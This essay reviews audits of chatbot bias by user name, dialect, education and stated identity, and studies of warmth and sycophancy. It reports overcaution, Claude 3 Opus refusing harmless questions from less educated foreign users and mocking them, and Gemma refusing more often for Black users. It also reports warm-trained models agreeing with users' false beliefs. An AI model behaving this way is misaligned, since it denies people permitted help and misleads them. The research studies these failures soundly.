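*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared replies to real users with replies to simulated ones. The researchers recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Gemini, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. The researchers also sent the same prompts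 to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with no information about the user.

The replies to real users were much more varied. When the prompt asked for companies, the recommendations without user information included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, while those given to real users included Tesla 35% of the time and Patagonia 37%. On one of the medical questions, the replies to real users included all four multiple-choice answers, some of which never appeared without user information.

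Wang and colleagues also tried three ways of imitating real users: adding an unrelated person's earlier chats, the earlier chats most relevant to the question, or a written profile. The profile generally produced more variety in recommendations than real accounts did, while the other two methods produced less.

This makes it harder to estimate the size of a real tone gap from an audit with inserted profiles. A profile that changes recommendations too much may also change tone too much. A name alone contains far less information than a full profile, so the error in a name audit could go in either direction. Wang and colleagues measured variety and test answers, not tone, and a model could recommend different companies to two people in exactly the same tone.

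Memory may not be the only cause of the extra variety. The ChatGPT and Gemini apps can also add instructions and information, such as the user's location, that an API request doesn't include. A fairer test would have each participant ask the question twice in the same app, once normally and once with personalisation turned off.

The same approach could measure tone. An auditor could recruit real users from two groups, have everyone send the same request, and score the replies without knowing who received them. The replies would reflect whatever the chatbot had stored about each person, so the auditor couldn't attribute a gap to race or gender alone. But the audit would show whether the groups get a different tone in practice, which a paired audit can't establish.

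A study that compares different groups of users needs many participants because it can't compare two replies to the same user under different identities. Wang and colleagues had 200 people per group for each chatbot when they compared Black and White users. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a tone gap only if *d* is about 0.28 or more. The 52.1% share for simpler language in OpenAI's audit corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.07 between two groups of users, if the scores follow a bell curve. To have the same chance of detecting a gap that small, a study would need about 2,800 people per group.

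## Audits that change the user's dialect or social status

An auditor can change a user's name without altering the request, but changing the dialect means rewording the request itself. The two versions may then differ in meaning, in formality, or in how well the chatbot understands them. Any of these differences can change the tone of a reply, even if the chatbot isn't reacting to the user's identity.

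Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found such problems in a collection of paired tweets from earlier work on dialect bias. The originals were almost certainly in African American English, and crowdworkers had translated them into standard American English. The instructions told the workers to spell out abbreviations, correct the punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the standard versions more formal. The workers also made changes that the instructions didn't ask for. In more than 10% of the cases Harvey and colleagues checked for swearing, the original contained more swear words than its translation. One worker turned an insulting tweet about men who can't take pain into a mild remark about their pain tolerance, followed by "What do you think?" If a chatbot answers the original more curtly, the insult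 could explain the difference as well as the dialect could.

A model can misunderstand one version of a prompt even when both versions mean exactly the same to a person. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" African American English and Singapore English often leave out the "is". Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 when the verb was there and 25 times out of 36 when it wasn't, typically by searching for other products. The difference is very large, though the exact rates are uncertain because the 144 prompts seem to come from only six questions, each written in six varieties and at four levels of formality.

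Replies that answer a different question are hard to score for tone. A list of other jackets, for example, isn't a colder answer to a question about washing one. An auditor could limit the tone comparison to pairs in which both replies address the request, and report how many pairs this excludes. But the excluded pairs may be the ones in which dialect speakers got the worst service, so a small tone gap in the rest would not mean that the chatbot served both groups equally well.

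### Producing the dialect version

| Method | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers write their own requests | Real grammar and vocabulary | People ask about different things, so the requests aren't pairs |
| People translate existing text | Both versions have roughly the same content | Translators may change the formality or the tone |
| A program applies grammatical rules | The auditor can inspect and repeat the changes | It misses most vocabulary and may change too little or too much |
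| A language model rewrites the text | Quick and fluent | It tends to exaggerate the dialect |

Harvey and colleagues recommend having speakers of each dialect write requests for the audit. To pair these requests, an auditor could ask speakers to put a fixed request into their own words, then ask other speakers whether the two versions mean the same thing.

When that is too expensive, Harvey and colleagues suggest using Multi-VALUE, a rule-based program. It uses a database in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 grammatical features are in 51 varieties of English. The program applies an obligatory feature every time it can, a moderately common one 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. The database lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English. As a result, many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, while some of the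 Appalachian ones had so many changes that the researchers discarded them and tried again.

Unchanged prompts make a tone gap look smaller. If the chatbot's replies to identical prompts don't differ on average, then

measured gap = share of prompts changed × gap among changed prompts

If the program that converts prompts into a dialect leaves 40% of them unchanged, a true gap of 0.5 points will be measured as 0.3. An auditor who finds a smaller gap for Chicano than for Appalachian English should check how many prompts the program changed for each dialect before concluding that the chatbot treats Chicano English speakers better. Harvey and colleagues also warn that results from converted prompts are evidence only of bias against a kind of text. To claim bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans, an auditor needs text that members of those groups wrote.

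An audit can also start from text written in dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional dialects, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native German speaker correct every translation. The dialect passages are therefore real writing, but both versions have the register of an encyclopedia, and a chatbot user would write differently.

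Audits of dialect need their own control, because a model may react to any text that departs from the standard language. Bui and colleagues made a noisy version of the standard German text by altering about half of its words, either adding typos or inserting, deleting or replacing words. In a test of which adjectives models associate with a writer, dialect produced stronger negative stereotypes than noise did on most traits, so the models were probably not reacting only to apparent errors. But a dialect as distant from standard German as North Frisian changes nearly every word, so altering half of them may be too weak a control.

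Harvey and colleagues varied formality separately from dialect. They sent each prompt to Rufus as written, then in lower case, then without punctuation, then with typos as well. Rufus gave incorrect answers significantly more often in African American, Indian and Singapore English than in standard American English, and typos widened the difference. A tone audit could use the same design to find out whether a chatbot is colder to dialect speakers or to anyone who types casually.

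### Native speakers rate ChatGPT's replies

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, asked speakers of ten varieties of English what they thought of ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. The varieties were standard American and standard British English, plus African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. The researchers took about 50 informal messages in each variety from existing collections, sent them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and instructed it to respond.

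They first checked whether the replies picked up the user's dialect. GPT-3.5 kept 78% of the distinctive features of standard American English and 72% of those of standard British English, but only 2% to 16% for the other eight dialects. The American and British figures overstate how much it adapted to those users. Most of the British features it kept are also standard in American English, so it would have used them anyway. The low figures make a tone audit easier, because a classifier that is biased against dialect is less likely to score the tone wrongly when a reply contains almost no dialect.

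At least 11 native speakers of each variety rated the replies. Each rater read twelve messages with their replies and scored every reply from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including condescension, respect and warmth. Six of the replies were GPT-3.5's defaults, three came from GPT-3.5 with instructions to match the style of the message, and three came from GPT-4 with the same instructions. In total, the raters scored 879 examples, with at most two raters for each.

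The first column below compares GPT-3.5's default replies to non-standard and standard varieties. The second shows how the replies to non-standard varieties changed when GPT-3.5 imitated the user's style, and the third shows how they changed when GPT-4 then replaced GPT-3.5.

| Quality | Default GPT-3.5, non-standard against standard | GPT-3.5 imitating, against its default | GPT-4 imitating, against GPT-3.5 imitating |
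|---|---|---|---|
| Condescending | +15% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Demeaning | +25% | Not significant | +1% |
| Stereotyping | +19% | +10% | +14% |
| Understands the message | −9% | −6% | +10% |
| Natural | −8% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Respectful | +10% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warm | Mostly similar | Not significant | +7% |

Replies to prompts in all eight non-standard varieties were more condescending than replies to prompts in either standard variety, and those for Jamaican and Singaporean English were among the most condescending. The percentages are presumably relative to the average for standard English. If that average was 2 out of 5 for condescension, a 15% increase would be 0.3 points.

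Replies to non-standard varieties were rated both more condescending and more respectful, which seems odd. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may have associated standard English with respect. Condescending replies are also often polite. Another possible explanation is that each variety had its own panel of raters, and a panel that tended to give high scores would raise both ratings. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the same panels gave lower scores for comprehension and naturalness. But it could explain part of the 15%, and the study can't rule this out because speakers of different varieties didn't rate the same replies.

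The study also wasn't a strict paired audit, because the messages came from different kinds of sources. The American and British messages were Reddit posts about cities, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the African American ones were tweets. The Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian ones were personal letters. A chatbot may well sound more presumptuous when it answers a letter to a friend than when it recommends a restaurant, whatever the dialect.

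Comparing the five sets of letters with each other partly avoids this problem. GPT-3.5's replies to Indian English were among the most demeaning and were rated the least warm, while its replies to Irish English were among the least demeaning and were rated the warmest. The kind of source can't explain this difference, but the letters' topics or the choice of raters could. A cleaner test would have translated each letter into standard English and had the same raters judge the replies to both versions.

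Fleisig and colleagues rated GPT-4 only when it was told to imitate the user, so the 15% and 25% gaps come from GPT-3.5. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but they also contained more stereotypes. One Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

GPT-4 also narrowed the gap in demeaning content, but only because its replies to speakers of standard English were more demeaning. Its imitations were 25% more demeaning than GPT-3.5's for the standard varieties and 1% more for the others. If GPT-3.5's original 25% gap carried over to its imitations, GPT-4 almost closed it without improving the replies to anyone. An auditor who reports only the gap would describe this as progress, so the report should also include each group's average.

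### Users described as less educated

Researchers can state a user's education more easily than they can write in a dialect, and the two often go together. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

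The main experiment used biographies of four users. Sharon is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, also had little schooling and writes in simple, non-native English. On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's weren't significant.

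Each combination has only one biography, so it's hard to tell what the models were reacting to. Jimmy differs from Sharon in schooling, dialect, job, gender, region and hobbies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had a language model write most of the biographies, and they acknowledge that these are caricatures that may exaggerate the effects.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of education better. It used one pair of biographies from the United States and one from Iran, and kept hobbies and other details the same within each pair. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

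| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

For GPT-4, education made no significant difference. Llama got much worse with any biography. Compared with no biography, it did 14 points worse for the less educated American and 21 points worse for the more educated one. An audit needs a placebo because comparing only the less educated American with no biography would make Llama seem to penalise users for having less education.

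Claude's results are the most worrying. It scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the more educated one, but 25.5 points lower when the user was Iranian. On TruthfulQA, the drops were about 2.5 and 11 points. An audit that varied only education among American users, or only nationality among educated users, would have missed most of this effect.

Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, because a refused question couldn't count as correct. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with between 3.0% and 3.8% for every other group and for questions with no biography. In one case, it declined to tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, and offered to chat about fishing and folk music instead. With no biography, it answered the same question correctly.

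Poole-Dayan and colleagues then read the refusals and marked any wording that was condescending, patronising or mocking. They found it in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in less than 1% of its refusals to more educated users and less than 1% of the other models' refusals. Claude refused less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time and less educated Americans 3.01% of the time. If 43.74% of the refusals in each group had such wording, condescending refusals made up about 4.8% of all replies to the foreign users and about 1.3% of all replies to the Americans.

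These are minimum estimates of condescension, because nobody checked the replies in which Claude chose an answer. The count also depends on the authors' judgement, and they could often tell which biography a reply belonged to because many replies mention the user's village or hobbies.

What counted as a refusal is also a little unclear. One published example is a reply in imitation Russian English that correctly names a bar graph and adds "Easy way to compare numbers, da?" Claude was supposed to pick one of the listed options, so the researchers may have counted any other kind of reply as a refusal. The bar graph reply's insulting tone makes it one of the clearest cases of a tone difference in this literature.

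Some of the mocking replies may have come from Claude taking the biography as a character to play. The prompt gave the biography and then the question, without saying that the biography described the user. In several examples, Claude answers as if it were the person described, saying that "my schoolin'" focused on practical things or that people "in my village" don't worry about investing. A real Jimmy would probably still feel mocked, but a chatbot that gets his details from a labelled user profile might not make the same mistake. An auditor could test this by adding "About the user:" before the biography.

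The biographies also change occupation along with schooling, so they can't show whether a model reacts to a person's job, income or rank. An auditor could separate these effects by changing one fact at a time. For example, two users might both run a garage, but one has an engineering degree and the other left school at 16. Another two might both be nurses, but only one manages the ward. The placebo would have to be a fact that doesn't suggest status, such as owning a blue bicycle, rather than an occupation, which Goel and colleagues used as the placebo in their audit of race.

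### Using a dialect or naming an identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of a user's dialect and stated identity on more than 24,000 replies from the open models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They gave the models the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each.

In three of the six conditions, the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, the instruction was in African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The last used a plain instruction in standard English, with no information about the user. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions. The printed African American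 English version contains "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which looks like a typo.

Qwen never refused. Gemma produced 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías count as refusals, but it cited a policy or said it couldn't help in only 38 of them. The other 1,705 were "soft" refusals, such as asking for the full prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence from Wikipedia.

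| What the prompt contained | Soft refusals by Gemma | Approximate share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Black", with gender and job | 630 | 28% |
| "White" or "Singaporean", with gender and job | 848 for the two together | 19% on average |
| African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Singlish | 16 | 1% |
| Plain instruction | 95 | 4% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets around the model's safety training. The counts for African American English don't support this, since Gemma gave slightly more soft refusals to the instruction in that dialect than to the plain one. Most of the large difference between dialect and stated identity comes from the high refusal rate for stated identities, including those of users who weren't Black. Only those prompts included a sentence about being a male sales executive, which may have caused the high rate. Singlish did get fewer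 refusals than the plain instruction, but each dialect was tested with only one wording, so something other than the dialect could be the cause.

The comparison between Black and White users is much cleaner because the prompts differ by one word. Stating that the user was Black raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that the label changed Gemma's behaviour, at least with this wording.

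The study contains little evidence about tone. Haq and Saldías used the regard classifier to score how negatively each reply portrayed its subject, and compared this with the Wikipedia text. Relative to the White conditions, the differences ranged from −0.008 for a stated Singaporean identity to +0.016 for Singlish. These are tiny, since a text's negative score runs from 0 to 1, and a reply can describe a politician more harshly without addressing the user more harshly. The paper includes one example of a difference in tone. After completing a sentence about anarchism in Algeria, a model told the Black sales executive, "Good luck with your sales work." It didn't say this to the White or Singaporean sales executive, but single replies vary by chance.

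Bui and colleagues also compared naming a writer's dialect with showing text written in it. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, prompts about two writers. One version said that one writer uses standard German and the other uses a dialect such as Bavarian. The other version showed a passage by each writer without naming the dialect. The models then matched adjectives to the writers or made decisions about them, such as which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers.

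Naming the dialect and showing it both produced strong stereotypes, and naming it usually produced stronger ones. In the decision task, the two versions' scores differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the named version was more biased in 88% of those. In the adjective task, the scores differed significantly in 44 of 60 comparisons, and the named version was more biased in 70% of those.

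The scores can overstate the underlying preference. They run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model made the stereotypical choice every time. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education when it saw only the passages, so it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. But a model forced to choose between two people can turn a slight preference into a nearly perfect score, as can a model judge forced to pick one of two similar replies. Rating each writer separately would show how large the preference is. The writers were also third parties, not users, and nobody measured how the models would talk to them.

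In both studies, the label had a bigger effect than the dialect. According to Bui and colleagues, earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite, with models showing little open bias when a prompt mentioned African Americans but strong negative stereotypes when it contained African American English. The two findings are compatible if developers have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups but have paid little attention to people who speak Bavarian. Bui and colleagues similarly note that safety work concentrates on problems such as racism and sexism.

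So an auditor can't assume that hints are safer than labels or the reverse. It would help to include a condition with both, which neither study did. A chatbot with a memory may know a user's race and also receive messages in dialect. With four conditions, the auditor can calculate whether the combination matters:

interaction = (tone with both − tone with label only) − (tone with dialect only − tone with neither)

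If the result is zero, dialect changes the tone by the same amount with or without the race label. If it is negative on a warmth scale, dialect lowers warmth more when the label is present. Such an interaction can be large, as in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results for Claude, where low education mattered far more for the Iranian user.

### The impression a prompt creates

The studies above compare models' inputs with their outputs. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) instead looked inside three small open models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) for signs of how they represent the person writing. The study used two dimensions from psychological research on stereotypes: warmth, which is how friendly a person's intentions seem, and competence, which is how able the person seems to act on them.

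Asking the models directly didn't work. When a prompt asked "What is your impression of me?", the models nearly always gave a flattering answer. Their answers matched the traits the messages were supposed to express only 48% to 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Deas and McKeown therefore trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They had each model write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous" or "caring, unintelligent". They then recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed each message. A probe learns one weight for each number, and in its usual form estimates

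probability of high competence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The best probes reached F1 scores of roughly 75% to 90% on messages not used in training. Human readers also mostly agreed with the intended traits, so the probes weren't just learning a version of incompetence specific to the models.

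The finding most relevant to tone is that all three models used more hedging and similar vague or inflated terms in reply to messages that the probe rated as less competent. Deas and McKeown applied the probes to 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and counted these terms in the replies. The pattern held after accounting for the lengths of the message and the reply. The fitted coefficients imply that a message with a competence probability of 0 would get 2.0 to 3.3 times as many of these terms as one with a probability of 1. Most differences between real users would be much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the probability by 0.1 goes with about an eighth more of these terms.

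Dialect also shifts the impression. On pairs of texts in African American English and standard English, the probes rated the African American English versions much less competent (t = −24.78) and slightly less warm (t = −3.89). The test apparently used all five versions of each probe on every pair. If the five versions gave nearly the same answers, the true values of *t* could be smaller by a factor of √5, about 2.2. The competence result would still be clearly significant, but the warmth result would shrink to about −1.7 and no longer be significant.

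Together, these results suggest how Lakisha could get hedged career advice if she wrote in African American English. The model would represent her as less competent because of her dialect, and would then hedge more. But Deas and McKeown didn't test the two steps together. The hedging results come from ordinary chat messages, and the dialect results don't include any replies.

The link between competence and hedging is also only a correlation. A vague question may make the user seem less competent and also need a more cautious answer, even if the model's impression of the user has no effect on its tone. Informality is another possible explanation. The messages that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for incompetent users contained more words like "gonna", and its probes gave low scores to tweets in general, including those in standard English.

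A direct test would change the model's internal activity while keeping the message the same. Researchers could send one request many times while shifting *h* along the direction that the probe associates with low competence. As a control, they could shift *h* by the same amount in a random direction. If only the shift toward low competence produced more hedging, the wording of the request couldn't explain the difference.

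## How much tone differences matter compared with content differences

An audit can establish that a chatbot hedges more with one group of users without showing that this harms anyone. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Users can perceive the difference in tone.
2. The difference changes what they feel, believe or do.
3. They did not want the chatbot to address them differently.
4. The difference follows group lines, so the same people keep getting the worse tone.

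If all four hold, a chatbot can harm a group by the way it talks to them, even when it gives everyone the same facts. It takes much less argument to show that a difference in content is harmful, because nobody wants a wrong answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may lose money without noticing anything odd about the reply.

### Differences in what users are told

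In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, on five kinds of question whose right answers never depended on the user's identity. The questions asked whether a symptom needs medical attention, what legal rights the user has, whether the user qualifies for a US government benefit, what starting salary the user should get, and what is true about politically charged subjects such as climate change.

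As the identity cue, the researchers used 8,011 real chats by 1,396 people from PRISM, a public dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They put each whole chat before each question. The models could answer only yes, no or a dollar figure, so the researchers could not score tone.

In some of the five areas, the models answered Black and White users, or women and men, significantly differently on more than half of the questions. The researchers tested for a shift in the probability of a "yes", and with thousands of chats per question even a tiny shift is statistically significant, so the result doesn't mean that half of the answers changed. For the medical and legal questions, they had also kept the ones on which each model's answer was least certain, which are the easiest to influence.

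Averaged over all the questions in an area, the differences were small. The largest salary gap was just over $400. Judging from the published plots, the average differences by gender and ethnicity on the yes-or-no questions appear to be about 0.1 or less in log odds. A difference of that size would raise a 50% probability of a "yes" to at most 52.5%. Larger differences on single questions may cancel out in these averages.

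The differences didn't consistently favour one group. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users and were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits. But they were more likely to advise most non-White groups to see a doctor, and Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men. On legal questions, the two models' differences tended to go in opposite directions.

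The chats differed in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright, so this wasn't a strict paired audit. The vast majority of the Black participants were from Africa, so the comparison by race is partly a comparison between continents. The study is good evidence that earlier chats affect later answers, but weaker evidence that the models reacted to race.

Content differences can be much larger than this. For example, Claude 3 Opus was less accurate when answering a less educated Iranian user. Even a small increase in the probability of a wrong answer means that some people get wrong answers they would otherwise not get.

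### Whether users can perceive a tone gap

People easily notice a difference in manner when researchers make it large. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had users rate chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The ratings differed by *d* = 2.32 overall, but by only 0.46 for excitement, which is probably the closest of the scale's three parts to pure tone.

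If the ratings follow a bell curve, these figures mean that a random rating of the more sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of the other 95% of the time for sycophancy overall and 63% of the time for excitement. In OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT, the equivalent figure for the clearest differences between female and male names was about 52%.

A user normally sees only the replies she gets, but a difference in tone can harm her even if she never discovers it. If hedged advice makes Lakisha decide against asking for a project, she loses the project even if she never learns that Emily got a firmer answer. The premise should therefore be that the tone of the replies a user gets affects her, whether or not she knows how the chatbot talks to anyone else.

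This weaker premise is plausible for some of the gaps in earlier sections. Speakers of eight varieties of English noticed condescension in GPT-3.5's replies, and anyone could notice Claude's imitation of a Russian accent without comparing it with other replies. For gaps as small as those between users with different names, the premise's plausibility depends on whether a difference in tone can influence people when it is too small for them to notice.

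### What a change of style does to users

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to chatbots with different styles. In *Mind the Style* (2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues had 312 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 to find an embassy on a map. About half got a friendly version and half a direct one. The friendly version scored 101.9 on a 19-item satisfaction questionnaire, and the direct one scored 95.9 (*d* = 0.36). Of the people who used the friendly version, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct one. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 4 to 24 percentage points.

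The friendly chatbot repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks, although Derner and colleagues describe the two versions as differing only in style. Repeating instructions is practical help, and it could by itself explain the friendly version's higher success rate. Another 158 people, who got written instructions and no chatbot, did better than either chatbot group.

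For *Polite But Boring?* (2026), Cox, Wester and van Berkel asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot based on GPT-4o then tried to change their minds in one of three styles, including a direct one and a polite one. The direct chatbot said things like "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke," while the polite one might ask whether the user had "considered perhaps" a healthier meal.

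Participants rated the direct style as more irritating (*d* = 0.70), more threatening to their freedom (*d* = 0.77) and less persuasive (*d* = 0.81). They said they would change their behaviour after 32.7% of the polite messages, compared with 10.8% of the direct ones. Each person took part in two scenarios, which the tests apparently treated as independent. If we halve the test statistic to allow for this, the difference in intentions across the three styles is still significant (p ≈ 0.035). But participants reported what they would do in an imaginary situation, and the polite messages often gave a reason for the advice when the direct ones did not.

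The polite messages used the same kind of hedging as Lakisha's reply, and people found them more persuasive, so an auditor can't assume that the group with more hedges is worse off. Lakisha's reply may still be worse than Emily's, because correcting someone's plan is different from answering a request for advice. Some participants called the direct chatbot condescending, and others said the same of the polite one, which one person compared to a parent.

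In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of warmth and competence. They randomly assigned 58 people, mostly students, to talk to versions of Gemini 2.0 with every combination of three levels of warmth and three of competence. Raising competence from its lowest level to its highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. For usefulness, the increases were 3.0 and 0.5.

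Competence is closer to content than to tone, so this result suggests that content matters about four times as much as tone for trust. The exact ratio means little, because there is no way to tell whether "minimal competence" is as extreme as "minimal warmth". Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came between the lowest and middle levels. Going from the middle level to the highest added only 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. If most chatbots are already fairly warm, making one slightly warmer for some users would hardly affect their trust.

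All of these contrasts are much larger than the typical gap in an audit by name. To estimate the effect of such a gap, suppose every reply is either fully friendly or fully direct. If women's replies win 52.1% of friendliness comparisons against men's, with ties split equally, then women's share of friendly replies is 4.2 percentage points higher. If effects add up in proportion, the gap would have 4.2% of the average effect of switching every reply from direct to friendly.

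| Outcome | Full change of style | Effect of a 52.1% tone gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (Derner and colleagues) | 6.0 points | 0.25 points |
| Finding the embassy (Derner and colleagues) | 14 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| Intention to change (Cox and colleagues) | 22 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 (Kadambi and colleagues) | 0.6 points | 0.03 points |

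The estimates in the last column are probably too high, since two ordinary ChatGPT replies differ much less than replies from chatbots that researchers designed to be opposites. Gaps by dialect or education can be many times larger, so these estimates don't apply to them.

### Varying tone and content separately

None of the audits in earlier sections measures both tone and correctness in the same replies and then estimates how much of the tone gap remains when the content is equal. Poole-Dayan and colleagues came closest. They measured accuracy on every question but looked for condescension only in refusals. Fleisig and colleagues had raters score replies for condescension and understanding of the message, but not for correctness.

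Experiments on flattery show how to separate tone from content. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) used four chatbots. Two changed their position to match the user's, and two kept a balanced view. In each pair, one chatbot complimented the user and the other kept a neutral tone, so researchers can compare a complimentary chatbot with a neutral one that takes the same position.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on personal conflicts that varied the content of the model's replies (whether it sided with the user) and their style (whether it was human-like). Siding with the user raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.12 points, while the human-like style raised it by 0.29, which was not significant. The effects on moral trust in the model were much closer, at 0.55 for siding with the user and 0.44 for the human-like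 style.

An auditor could apply the same method to real replies. Suppose Emily gets firm advice to lead a project and Lakisha gets hedged advice to take on extra duties. The auditor rewrites the replies to produce the two missing combinations, firm advice about extra duties and hedged advice about a project. Raters check that replies with the same content make the same recommendations and that replies with the same tone sound equally firm. The auditor then gives each version to randomly chosen users and records how many speak to their manager within a month. Here are some invented results:

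| | Lead a project | Take on extra duties |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tone | 30% | 22% |
| Hedged tone | 27% | 17% |

The total gap between Emily's reply and Lakisha's is 30 − 17 = 13 points. The effect of tone is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of content is the average difference between the columns:

tone = [(30 − 27) + (22 − 17)] / 2 = 4 points

content = [(30 − 22) + (27 − 17)] / 2 = 9 points

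The effects of tone and content always add up to the total effect. In this example, an auditor who measured only the total would blame tone for a loss that came mostly from worse advice. Detecting the 4-point effect of tone with 80% probability would take about 3,600 users. The rewriting is the difficult part because some hedges change what a reply claims. The auditor would have to drop pairs in which tone and content can't be separated.

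### Warmer models and accuracy

Tone and content may also be linked inside the model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten conversations.

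The warmer models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, higher than the average for any of the four tests.) The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

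Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from people, who often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to be kind. To check whether the training process itself caused the errors, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

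*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. After training on the original replies, the models' average accuracy fell by about 7 points on common misconceptions, 7 on general knowledge and 5 on medicine. After training on the warm replies, it fell by about 6, 7 and 5. If training on the original replies lowers accuracy about as much as training on warm ones, warmth can't be the main cause of the decline.

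The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and each control has a weakness. Cold replies are also direct and concise, which might improve accuracy and make warmth look worse. The other study used original replies that no model had rewritten. If rewriting improved the old ChatGPT replies in other ways, that could have hidden any harm from warmth. A better control would have the same model rewrite every reply in a neutral tone.

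In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on two versions of a smaller set of examples, one with a warm tone throughout and one with a tone suited to each kind of request. The uniformly warm models did as well as the others or slightly better on questions about common misconceptions, but they scored 7 to 29 points lower on a test of whether a model sticks to its beliefs under pressure. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' results for users with false beliefs. Warmth may make a model less likely to contradict someone without reducing its knowledge.

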